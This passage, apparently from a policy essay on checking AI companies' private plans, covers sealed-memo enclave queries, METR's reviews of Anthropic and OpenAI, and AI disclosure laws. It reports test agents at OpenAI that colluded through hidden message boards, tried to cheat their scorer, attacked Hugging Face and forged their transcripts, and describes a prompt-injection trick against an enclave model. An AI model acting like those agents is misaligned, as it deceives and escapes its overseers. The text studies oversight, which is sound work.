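Suppose Ostler has sealed its memo to the board, and a regulator then proposes 20 yes-or-no questions. Ostler approves them, and the two sides choose an open model to answer. Ostler loads the memo into an enclave, which checks it against the published hash. The model reads the memo, a simple program outside the model's control lets through exactly 20 answers, and the enclave erases the rest. Five of the answers might be these:

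| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does the memo describe a step that Ostler has not announced? | Yes |
| Does that step conflict with the promise to offer everybody the best system? | Yes |
| Does the memo say that the board has approved the step? | Yes |
| Does the step depend on Ostler being ahead of its competitors? | Yes |
| Does the memo discuss selling the company? | No |

Each answer has two possible values, so 20 answers have 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. They reveal at most 20 bits of information, whatever the model does, because the program blocks any longer output. By comparison, a 2,000-word memo contains roughly 12,000 bits, at the common estimate of one bit per letter. The answers reveal even less when people can guess them. If everyone is already 99% sure that an answer is "no", it reveals less than a tenth of a bit on average.

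If the regulator also allows "cannot tell", which would be sensible, the limit rises to about 32 bits.

The limit protects most of the memo but may not protect its most valuable sentence. Fourteen well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify the right sentence among the 12,000 in the earlier example of a guessable plan, because 14 answers can distinguish 2^14, or 16,384, possibilities. Ostler therefore has to review the questions as a set, and keep a running total if the regulator returns every quarter with 20 more.

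The model can also give wrong answers. If it errs on 2% of questions, there is a 33% chance of at least one mistake in 20. *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* proposes letting companies appeal. A wrongly accused company should have some document that clears it, which it can load into the enclave before asking a second question that both sides approve. If Ostler's memo were about withdrawing an outdated system, the company could show this without revealing which system. Each appeal reveals about one more bit of information.

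### Objections

Some people doubt that the enclaves themselves are secure. *Attestable Audits* (2025), by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, describes a prototype for running safety tests in enclaves on Amazon's cloud and mentions several known kinds of attack. One is the side channel, in which an attacker learns a secret from something incidental, such as how long a calculation takes. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026), Gloria Z considers it unclear whether enclaves' security assumptions are acceptable for governing AI. That depends on who might attack, since a regulator and a company that both fear being caught can tolerate weaknesses that two hostile governments could not.

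A more basic objection is that Ostler might load a memo that its directors don't follow. Attestation identifies the program that read the memo but can't establish whether the directors follow it. Sealing the memo beforehand doesn't help, since Ostler could seal a respectable memo that its directors ignore.

The best reply is to load far more than one document. A model can read every email, budget and set of minutes that the board produced in a year, and the eight members of Congress who are told about covert action could never read that much. Twenty yes-or-no answers about 100,000 documents still reveal at most 20 bits. To hide the third step, the directors would have to keep it out of every document. But Ostler would decide which documents to load, and could leave some out.

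Ostler could also mislead the model by hiding a line in the memo that tells any AI reader to report that the plan matches the website, a trick called prompt injection. Both sides need to inspect the model, so it has to be open, and Ostler could practise on its own copy until the trick worked. A secret model would prevent such practice, but the regulator could not then fully check what was running. *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* suggests letting the enclave choose at random among several models, so that a trick has to fool all of them, and letting each side add a filter that the other cannot study.

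Ordinary euphemism may be harder to guard against. If the memo contained the phrase "concentrating our best capabilities where they can do most good", a human reader might miss the meaning too. A model that had also read the budget would be more likely to notice that the sales department disappears in 2028.

The regulator may also ask the wrong questions, because the third step is a deep secret. A broad question, such as whether anything in these papers would make a customer who relied on the website feel misled, could catch it, but it would leave much to the model's judgement, and Ostler would have a good excuse for refusing to sign it. The paper *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* proposes sending a person first. An independent auditor would work inside the company, with access to its data and some of its code, find out which questions to ask, and set up the enclave to answer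 them regularly. The auditor would return from time to time to check that the enclave was still reading the company's real records and to look for new questions.

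## Outside reviewers who read what the public cannot

A few outsiders have already worked inside AI companies, read confidential files and published their conclusions. Most of them belong to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models and examines companies' arguments about risk. METR is a third-party assessor, an outside organisation allowed to see non-public material and report a judgement on it. Only some lessons from its work apply to checking a company's plans, because METR has studied what AI systems might do rather than what a company's leaders intend.

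### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's first review of this kind came out in October 2025. Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible, and METR agreed. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both the unredacted and the redacted drafts, so METR could see what the public was missing. Anthropic also answered questions in writing and let the reviewers interview staff. In a March 2026 review of a similar report, METR (2026) again saw the passages Anthropic had removed, five this time, and discussed the removals.

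METR has also disagreed in public. In May 2026 it found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated R&D, in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI (METR 2026). Anthropic planned changes to its report in response. METR then published its original review alongside an updated one, with an appendix on the differences.

The review of 20 October 2026 was smaller. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of a report Anthropic had written in August. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case about misalignment in eight claims, one of which is that severe misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely to have gone undetected. Anthropic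 concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk. A conclusion based on limited capabilities soon becomes outdated, because the models keep getting more capable.

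Some of METR's reservations came from examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers therefore know that the missing examples reflected badly on Anthropic, but not what they were. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or blacked out any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept their conclusions.

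Two weeks later METR published the results of a much larger study. From 12 August to 29 October its staff had worked with Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They saw measurements from several stages of training, figures on computing power, test scores of unreleased models and forecasts for future ones, and interviewed Anthropic employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a best guess that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

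This time Anthropic used its right to redact, removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

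### How far to trust a judgement based on secret evidence

METR negotiates the right to tell readers whether a company has removed anything and whether METR's findings depend significantly on what is missing. Its November report also lists in a table the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can tell which conclusions rest on published evidence. For example, METR could publish that Anthropic's scores on a standard collection of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Readers who distrust METR's overall judgement can still argue about that number.

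A favourable review should reassure readers more if the reviewer would usually have criticised a bad report. As an invented example, suppose a reviewer approves 90% of sound risk reports and 30% of unsound ones. Approval then triples the odds that a report is sound, so a reader who was 50% confident that it was sound should become 75% confident. If the company can get half of all criticisms removed before publication, the reviewer will appear to approve 95% of sound reports and 65% of unsound ones, and the same reader should become only 59% confident.

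METR's approval means something by this test because METR criticised Anthropic in May and again in October. A company's veto over publication is still a problem even if the company is not known to have used it, because readers see only the reviews that were published, just as they see only the sealed plans that a company chooses to open.

Secret evidence is easier to accept when the reviewer only has to report it than when the reviewer has to interpret it. If METR had counted a company's chips, readers would need to trust only its honesty and its arithmetic. The evidence on acceleration was much less clear. METR's staff disagreed, and their view of what might slow Anthropic down changed several times as they received more detailed information. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Readers would also have to rely on a reviewer's judgement about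 a company's plans, since two honest people can read the same memo and disagree about what the board meant.

### Seven questions about the attack on Hugging Face

METR's investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 was far more detailed but narrower. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that in July, AI agents OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

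METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened after OpenAI gave agents a set of hacking exercises, many of them accidentally impossible. About 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another found they could leave messages in a shared software store. They used it to look for ways to cheat the automatic scorer, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face in search of clues about how the scorer worked.

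Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, each recording everything an agent had done and reasoned. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of intrusion, and METR pointed out that the selection was incomplete. OpenAI then invited the team back and searched for every agent that had used the main message board. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had, bringing the total to about 1,300.

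The extra days helped correct a mistake. Until its third visit, the team thought "PHASEONE", a term that kept turning up in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects, when it was the name of an agent.

METR also tested whether the transcripts were complete. It picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. A regulator could check a company's plans in the same way, by collecting emails that Ostler had sent to investors and suppliers and looking for copies in Ostler's file. If a tenth of them were missing, the regulator would know that the file was incomplete. This check would not detect a memo that Ostler had never sent outside the company.

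The records were incomplete, and some were also false. Some agents had worked out how to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran, and METR found such forgeries in at least 96 transcripts. All of them were small, obvious tests, but METR could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had made up about 5% of the attackers. The agents made mistakes and tended to describe the attackers' behaviour too charitably. METR did not notice them lying but was not confident that it would have caught them. Anyone who asked an AI model to read 100,000 board papers at Ostler would have the same problem and less chance of checking the answers against an outside record.

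What METR could establish depended mostly on the scope, which it agreed with OpenAI on 29 July. It had seven questions to answer:

1. Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them internally or only testing them?
2. What instructions had the agents received?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate?
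7. Did the hacking exercises contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement left out how the behaviour had arisen in training and how to correct it, whether it was part of a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned remedies. It could not question the research model that made up about 95% of the attackers. OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from using that model.

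The agreed dates ran from 26 June to 13 July. But OpenAI had said publicly that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that they continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July. METR's scope therefore covered the agents in detail but hardly covered the company. Readers of its report cannot tell whether OpenAI's staff noticed the message boards in May or, if they did, what they decided to do. There may be a good answer, but METR had agreed to a scope that excluded the question.

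A company could mislead people about its plans even with an honest reviewer, by limiting what the reviewer reads. If Ostler let METR read everything about its coding assistant from January to June, METR could truthfully report that the private plan matched the website, because the third step is about withdrawing the assistant and the memo is dated July.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

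The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts are partly compatible. A company can have a sensible rule about how staff pass on secrets, an employee can break it while doing an assigned job, and the punishment can still frighten other staff. Outsiders cannot tell how serious the breach was without seeing the messages, and OpenAI can say that they are confidential.

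Reviewers need employees who speak freely. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR could not search OpenAI's systems itself. It had to ask for data, and it relied on conversations with nine OpenAI researchers to understand how the company had put the data together. Staff who worry about their jobs will probably still answer a direct question, but they are less likely to mention something the reviewer did not know to ask about. An unprompted remark may be the only way a reviewer learns of a deep secret, such as Ostler's third step.

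Staff sometimes know things that a company's documents do not convey. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, reports that David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in the same week as the dismissals. Robinson had led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch, and he now called the industry's path unacceptable. A reviewer checking those reports against OpenAI's files would have learned much more from an hour with Robinson.

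Companies could reduce the danger by agreeing with the reviewer beforehand, in writing, on what staff may say and through which channel. If OpenAI and METR had such an agreement and published it, outsiders would at least know which rule the three allegedly broke.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei thought that no promise to slow down AI development could be verified without such access, and he committed Anthropic to providing it unilaterally.

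Anthropic announced the arrangement on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues working on alignment. METR is the only evaluator on the top of three tiers. Evaluators on the middle tier receive less information but may publish without permission. Those on the bottom tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

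Under the new terms, Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports. It can still remove certain kinds of information, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built. METR may describe the kind of information Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified.

Practice can lag far behind such terms. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the November report, which is much broader than the categories announced three weeks earlier. The study had begun in August, so it may have been running under an older agreement. The first report that METR's embedded team starts and finishes under the new agreement will be a better test.

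| Review | What METR saw | Anthropic's or OpenAI's power over the report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts and 70,000 messages and files | Could remove any non-public information, and did remove some |
| Anthropic, 20 October 2026 | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact, and did neither |
| Anthropic, 5 November 2026 | Internal data, forecasts and interviews | Could remove any non-public information, and removed most of the best evidence |
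| Anthropic, embedded team | Much of what its own risk teams see | No veto, and may redact only certain categories |

### Who pays, who chooses and who can end it

Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments. Companies give it access to their models and free credits to use them, and METR estimates that it spent about $400,000 of OpenAI's credits in six days. The credits seem a minor concern, since METR needed them to analyse OpenAI's data and could not have used them to pay salaries.

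METR's dependence on access is more serious, because an evaluator that no company will let in has little to report. METR admitted in a footnote to its Hugging Face report that it knew while writing that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It says that this affected its judgement calls during drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. The admission is a reason to think that METR's criticisms are, if anything, on the mild side.

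Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the things an evaluator needs and says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. However, Anthropic still chooses the evaluators and decides which tier each belongs on. Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors work inside the largest banks, but banks do not choose their supervisors and cannot dismiss them.

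Gyges (2026) makes this objection forcefully in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, and also argues that METR has too few people and is too close to the companies socially. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

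The point about social ties is fair but hard to act on immediately, because few people understand these systems well enough to assess them, and many of those people know each other. The point about revocable access is the strongest, and nothing in the terms announced a month later stops Anthropic from ending the arrangement. Ending it would embarrass the company, which might be enough to deter it in an ordinary year but might not be if METR had just found something terrible. An evaluator chosen by a government and protected by law would be in a stronger position.

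### From testing models to examining decisions

Most outside assessment still concerns particular models. AVERI, the nonprofit that tested Google's model without seeing its weights, wants audits to cover the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes decisions about safety. Its reason is that a model can pass every test while its owner protects it badly, uses a more dangerous version internally or ignores its own safety staff.

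It has proposed four levels of assurance for how much an audit can establish. The lowest resembles the best current practice, in which outsiders examine particular systems for a limited time and take much of what the company tells them on trust. Each higher level requires more access and less reliance on the company's word. At the fourth, auditors would check continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company was trying to deceive them, and the results would be reliable enough to support an international treaty. METR's October review, which relied on one document written by Anthropic, belongs near the bottom of this scale. The embedded team should be able to reach a higher level, but nothing reported about it suggests that it could withstand a determined attempt at deception.

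Apollo Research, which tests AI models for signs that they are scheming against their developers, has proposed what it calls process reviews, which come closer still to checking plans. Outsiders would examine how a developer reacted to warning signs during a training run. The message boards at OpenAI would have been an ideal case. A reviewer would have started with the first sign of them in May, found out who saw it and whom they told, then read what the managers decided and checked whether anyone did it. This would have shown how OpenAI treats a warning when an interruption would slow it down.

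A process review is useful for checking plans because a decision made under pressure is better evidence of what leaders want than a memo is. For example, Anthropic's current policy promises to delay in certain circumstances. Reviewers can't tell from the policy whether the company would do so, but it would help to see whether staff stopped on a few past occasions when a warning arrived. But a process review needs a warning sign to start from, and Ostler's third step might not produce one until the day Ostler stopped selling access.

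An evaluator that worked inside several companies could also compare them, which none of them can do alone. Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on how its competitors are doing, which it often cannot know. METR has already looked inside those competitors for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In principle, METR could tell Anthropic whether the conditions for a delay were met without passing on anyone's secrets, but the companies would all have to agree, and Anthropic would learn something about its rivals from a "yes".

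### Whether anyone has reviewed a strategy

No published review appears to have covered an AI company's long-term strategy. METR came closest in November, when it read Anthropic's forecasts for future models. A forecast covers what a company expects to be able to build, while a plan also covers what it intends to do with the result, such as selling it, restricting it or keeping it. METR was asking how fast Anthropic was progressing and had no reason to ask about those intentions.

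Giving reviewers the same access as employees might not help, because ordinary employees do not see everything. METR's team can presumably read Anthropic's full safety roadmap, as the company's own staff can. But six reviewers with the same access as Ostler's risk team would never see the memo to the board. To check a plan, a reviewer would need the board's papers and the right to question directors.

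Given those, a reviewer could answer most of the six questions reasonably well. A reviewer who is in the building when the board approves a plan knows that the record existed on that date. One who returns each quarter and keeps notes would catch most later changes, provided they kept a copy or a hash of the text outside the company. A reviewer can also ask the people responsible for the budget whether they are following the same plan as the directors, which is the best test short of a court's power to question witnesses under oath. Randomly sampling messages, as the METR team did, partly checks whether the record is complete.

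Human reviewers are best suited to comparing the plan with the company's public statements, since this takes judgement and only needs a short answer. The company would also be most tempted to suppress that answer. Anthropic's reasons for keeping evidence private include commercial sensitivity, and almost anything in a strategy is commercially sensitive. The reviewer's terms should therefore guarantee in advance the right to publish one sentence saying whether the private plan contradicts what the company has told the public, whatever else the company removes.

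METR has in effect tried the sixth question, whether a company acts as its leaders say. In an essay on 12 September, Amodei urged the industry to improve its models more slowly. Chan and Huamani point out that METR was studying Anthropic at the time and later found the company moving about twice as fast as a year before. This finding gives anyone checking whether Anthropic later slows down a starting speed that the company did not calculate itself. It does not show that Amodei was a hypocrite, because much of the acceleration came before the essay and he was calling for companies to slow down together.

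## Laws that make companies keep the full text and show it to officials

METR can read Anthropic's files because Anthropic allows it. Since 2025, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have written rules that depend less on a company's goodwill. The rules require the largest AI companies to describe how they manage the risk of a catastrophe, publish at least part of that description, and either keep the full text or give it to officials.

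The central document is a framework, in which a company explains how it looks for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. The three state laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve the model helping somebody make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control. A company's long-term aims belong in its framework only where they affect such risks.

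| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public sees | Redacted framework | Redacted framework | Redacted framework and audit report | Summaries |
| Officials see | The same, plus summaries on internal use | The same, plus summaries on internal use | The same, plus summaries on internal use | The full framework and a report on each model |
| Company keeps | Full text for five years | Full text for five years | Full text for five years, audit report for longer | Technical documentation for ten years after release |
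| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Fines possible since August 2026 |

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, places most of its duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework covering ten subjects, including how it tests for dangerous abilities, how it protects its weights, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. It must review the framework every year and publish any important change, along with the reasons for it, within 30 days. The law firm Alston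 & Bird gives the law's starting date as 1 January 2026.

A company may black out passages when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. The redacted passage becomes what Pozen calls a shallow secret. But no clause in the act entitles an official to read the full text, so the attorney general would have to rely on other powers, such as discovery in a lawsuit.

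SB 53 also bans misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk, how the company manages it, and whether the company follows its framework. A reasonable statement made in good faith is exempt even if it is wrong. Ostler's promise to offer everybody its best system is about sales, so the ban would not cover it.

The part of SB 53 closest to Ostler's third step is its rule on internal use. A company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risks from its internal use of its own models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. If Ostler kept its strongest system for itself, the summaries would start to cover a system that customers could not buy, and an attentive official might ask why. But Ostler would not have to say that it had planned all along to withhold the system, and the public could not obtain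 the summaries through a records request.

The largest fine is $1 million per violation, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 26 minutes. The list of violations matters more than the size of the fine, because it includes a company's failure to comply with its own framework. Companies used to risk only their reputations when they dropped parts of these documents. California can now hold a company to its published framework until the company publishes a different one.

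New York originally went further. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (RAISE Act, 2025) would have let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division read a company's safety protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. The company would have had to keep the full text for as long as the model was in use and for five years after. Fines would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

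None of this took effect. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed those changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Lawmakers replaced much of the text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has the same ten subjects, grounds for redaction and five-year period for keeping the full text as California's SB 53. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the fines fell to a tenth of their original size and that, unlike SB 53, the act does not protect whistleblowers.

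Of everything New York gave up, the officials' right to read the full text was the most valuable for checking a company's plans. The act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to receive the quarterly summaries, and lets it consider further reporting rules, including "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office". The clause doesn't specify whether companies could redact the frameworks first. If the office demanded the full text, New York could recover much of what it lost without passing another law.

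### Illinois sends in an auditor

Illinois passed its law on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it the first state law to require independent audits of these developers. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required such audits every year from 2030, according to a State Assembly committee's analysis, but the final act does not require them.

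The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year, starting 1 January 2028. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including the full text of anything the company has published with redactions. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The company may forbid the auditor to take notes, make copies or remove documents, and may require the auditor to read everything on its premises.

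Auditors work under nearly the same conditions as the eight members of Congress who are told about covert action, but they are in a stronger position. The act requires auditors to have experience of employing or contracting technical experts. The lead auditor signs a report, which the company must publish, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The report must assess the company's internal controls in detail and explain any important departure from the rules.

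The audit covers compliance with the act's whole section on frameworks, including its limits on redaction and its ban on misleading statements. An auditor should therefore check whether each redaction was necessary and whether the redacted text contradicts the company's public statements about risk. Nobody working for California or New York has a clear right to make these checks.

In Illinois, the company must keep the auditor's complete report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards. State officials get a redacted copy, even when they ask for the report. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public records requests, although nothing requires the company to give them one.

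Companies also choose their auditors, and the act does not stop a company from replacing a strict one the following year. Because the audit is about risk management, an auditor would need a good argument to see a memo about future sales, but could reasonably ask for the minutes of a decision to use a powerful model in-house, which the framework must cover.

### What the European Union's officials receive

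The EU regulates the same companies through its AI Act, and a voluntary code explains how to comply with it. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

A company that signs must give the EU's AI Office "(unredacted) access" to its framework, and to every update, within five business days of adopting it. Each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed. According to the law firm BCLP, signatories also send the office a report on each model before putting it on the market. They publish summaries, without the sensitive parts, where doing so helps to assess or reduce the risks.

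The AI Office has its own dated copies, so it doesn't have to trust a company to preserve the text. It can also compare the full version with what the company has published elsewhere, including in California.

The code also comes closer to covering company strategy than any of the American laws. A company's framework must include planned measures as well as existing ones, and an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have already reached. At least once a year, the company must assess whether its framework suits the way it expects to develop, sell and use its models over the next 12 months. The code also covers information that companies submit about "future business activities", which officials are to treat as subject to change.

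Suppose Ostler plans to stop selling its strongest system in March 2028. An assessment written in January 2027 covers only the period to January 2028, so it can leave the plan out. One written in June 2027 would have to take the plan into account, if the writer knew about it. But only the board has seen the memo, so a conscientious member of the safety staff might write that Ostler will keep selling its strongest system to everybody. The AI Office would probably also have to ask for the assessment, because the code's notification rule covers the framework and its updates.

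Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* says it can fine a company for refusing an information request, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says it can also do so for incomplete or misleading answers. These powers apply whether or not a company has signed the code. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the largest fine would be €600 million, or 11 days' revenue. Requests must still serve the AI Act, so officials could more easily ask how a plan affects the risks from Ostler's models than whether it is fair to customers.

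### How much the frameworks promise

All these rules depend on what companies write in their frameworks. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, graded the frameworks of twelve companies in 2025. It used 65 criteria drawn from industries where accidents can kill many people. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses and evaluates them, reduces them, and governs the whole process.

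The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve documents on every criterion would have scored 52%. Nearly all the frameworks lacked a numerical limit on acceptable risk, a level of ability at which the company would pause development, and a systematic search for unknown risks.

SaferAI compared new frameworks with the standards of much older industries, so low scores were to be expected. It graded what the companies wrote, and a company might behave better or worse than its framework. Some companies have since rewritten theirs. But the missing features are the ones that would make a framework easy to check. An outsider can find out whether a company stopped at a stated threshold, but would struggle to show that it had failed to take "appropriate measures".

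The state laws may make this worse, because a company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less. Anthropic already describes the goals in its published roadmap as "not hard commitments". New York's new office may be able to reject the vaguest answers, because New York requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California requires them to describe only how they approach it.

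### A sentence blacked out in 2026

On 1 September 2026 Ostler publishes its framework in California with one sentence blacked out: "We expect to reach our second threshold in early 2028 and will then reserve our strongest system for internal use." Ostler explains in a note that the sentence contains a forecast that would help competitors. The date would help them but the rest hardly would, and a stricter reading of the act would have let Ostler hide only the date.

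In March 2029 an official wants to read the sentence. If the five years run from publication, which the act does not specify, Ostler must keep the text until September 2031. A Californian official can ask for it, but Ostler can refuse, and the attorney general would then have to look for another legal power or a reason to sue. Ostler might also say it has lost the file. Losing it would breach the duty to keep it, but the section on fines doesn't mention this duty. The attorney general could argue that a redacted document with no surviving original does not comply with the act, but a court might disagree.

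If Ostler does produce a sentence, the official can check only that it fits under the black bar, because he or she has no independent copy to compare it with. The state could have solved this by making companies publish a hash of the full text alongside the redacted version, but none of the three states requires one.

New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it does not cover the September 2026 document. Any redacted version that Ostler publishes under the act starts its own five-year period for keeping the full text. In Illinois, the duty to publish a framework begins in January 2028. If the redacted sentence is still in the framework then, an auditor will have read it by 2029 and should have asked whether the redaction was necessary, but if Ostler deleted it in 2027, the auditor may never learn that it existed.

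If Ostler signed the EU code, the AI Office has had the sentence since September 2026. Its officials can read both the forecast and the intention, then check whether Ostler stopped selling its strongest system in 2028.

By 2029 the forecast is also of little use to a competitor. The laws could have required companies to publish redacted passages once the reason for hiding them had passed, just as a sealed commitment should be opened by a set date. Instead, Ostler may delete the sentence in 2031 even if no one outside the company has read it.

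### Selling shares to the public

Securities law requires a company that wants to sell shares to the American public to file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its main part, the prospectus, describes the company's business, finances, risks and owners, and how it plans to use the money it raises. The company can first submit a confidential draft. The SEC's staff send questions, and the company revises the draft. It must publish the filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. The SEC normally publishes the questions and answers later.

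If the prospectus misstates something important, or omits a fact that investors needed to avoid being misled, people who bought the shares can sue for their losses. They do not have to prove intent to deceive, the requirement that made Brockman's notes hard to use. Directors and the banks selling the shares can also be liable unless they investigated with reasonable care, so their lawyers have a strong motive to read the board's papers first.

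These rules would catch Ostler's third step more easily than any others in this section. A prospectus that described growing sales of the coding assistant but not the board's approved plan to stop selling the strongest system would omit something any investor would want to know. Ostler would have to disclose the plan, drop it or put off selling shares.

A careful lawyer might also avoid stating the step outright, particularly if it depended on events, by writing in the prospectus that Ostler "may limit access to its most capable systems in future". This would be true, and most readers would take it for boilerplate. Investors must sue within three years of the offering, and the law protects them, not customers or the public. Ostler could avoid the prospectus altogether by staying private. It would still be illegal for Ostler to defraud its investors, but they would generally have to prove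 intent.

In 2026, Anthropic submitted a draft filing to the SEC, then published its filing on 26 October. According to Fortune's account, the new shareholders would have little power. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share held through the seven co-founders' holding company carries 50.1% of the vote. The founders lose that control once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

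The filing helps anyone checking Anthropic's plans because it shows whose intentions matter. If the founders and the trustees agree, the public shareholders cannot outvote them. The filing also reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic had published similar figures before, but a false figure could cost it far more in a prospectus than in a blog post.

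### Federal rules that the public cannot read

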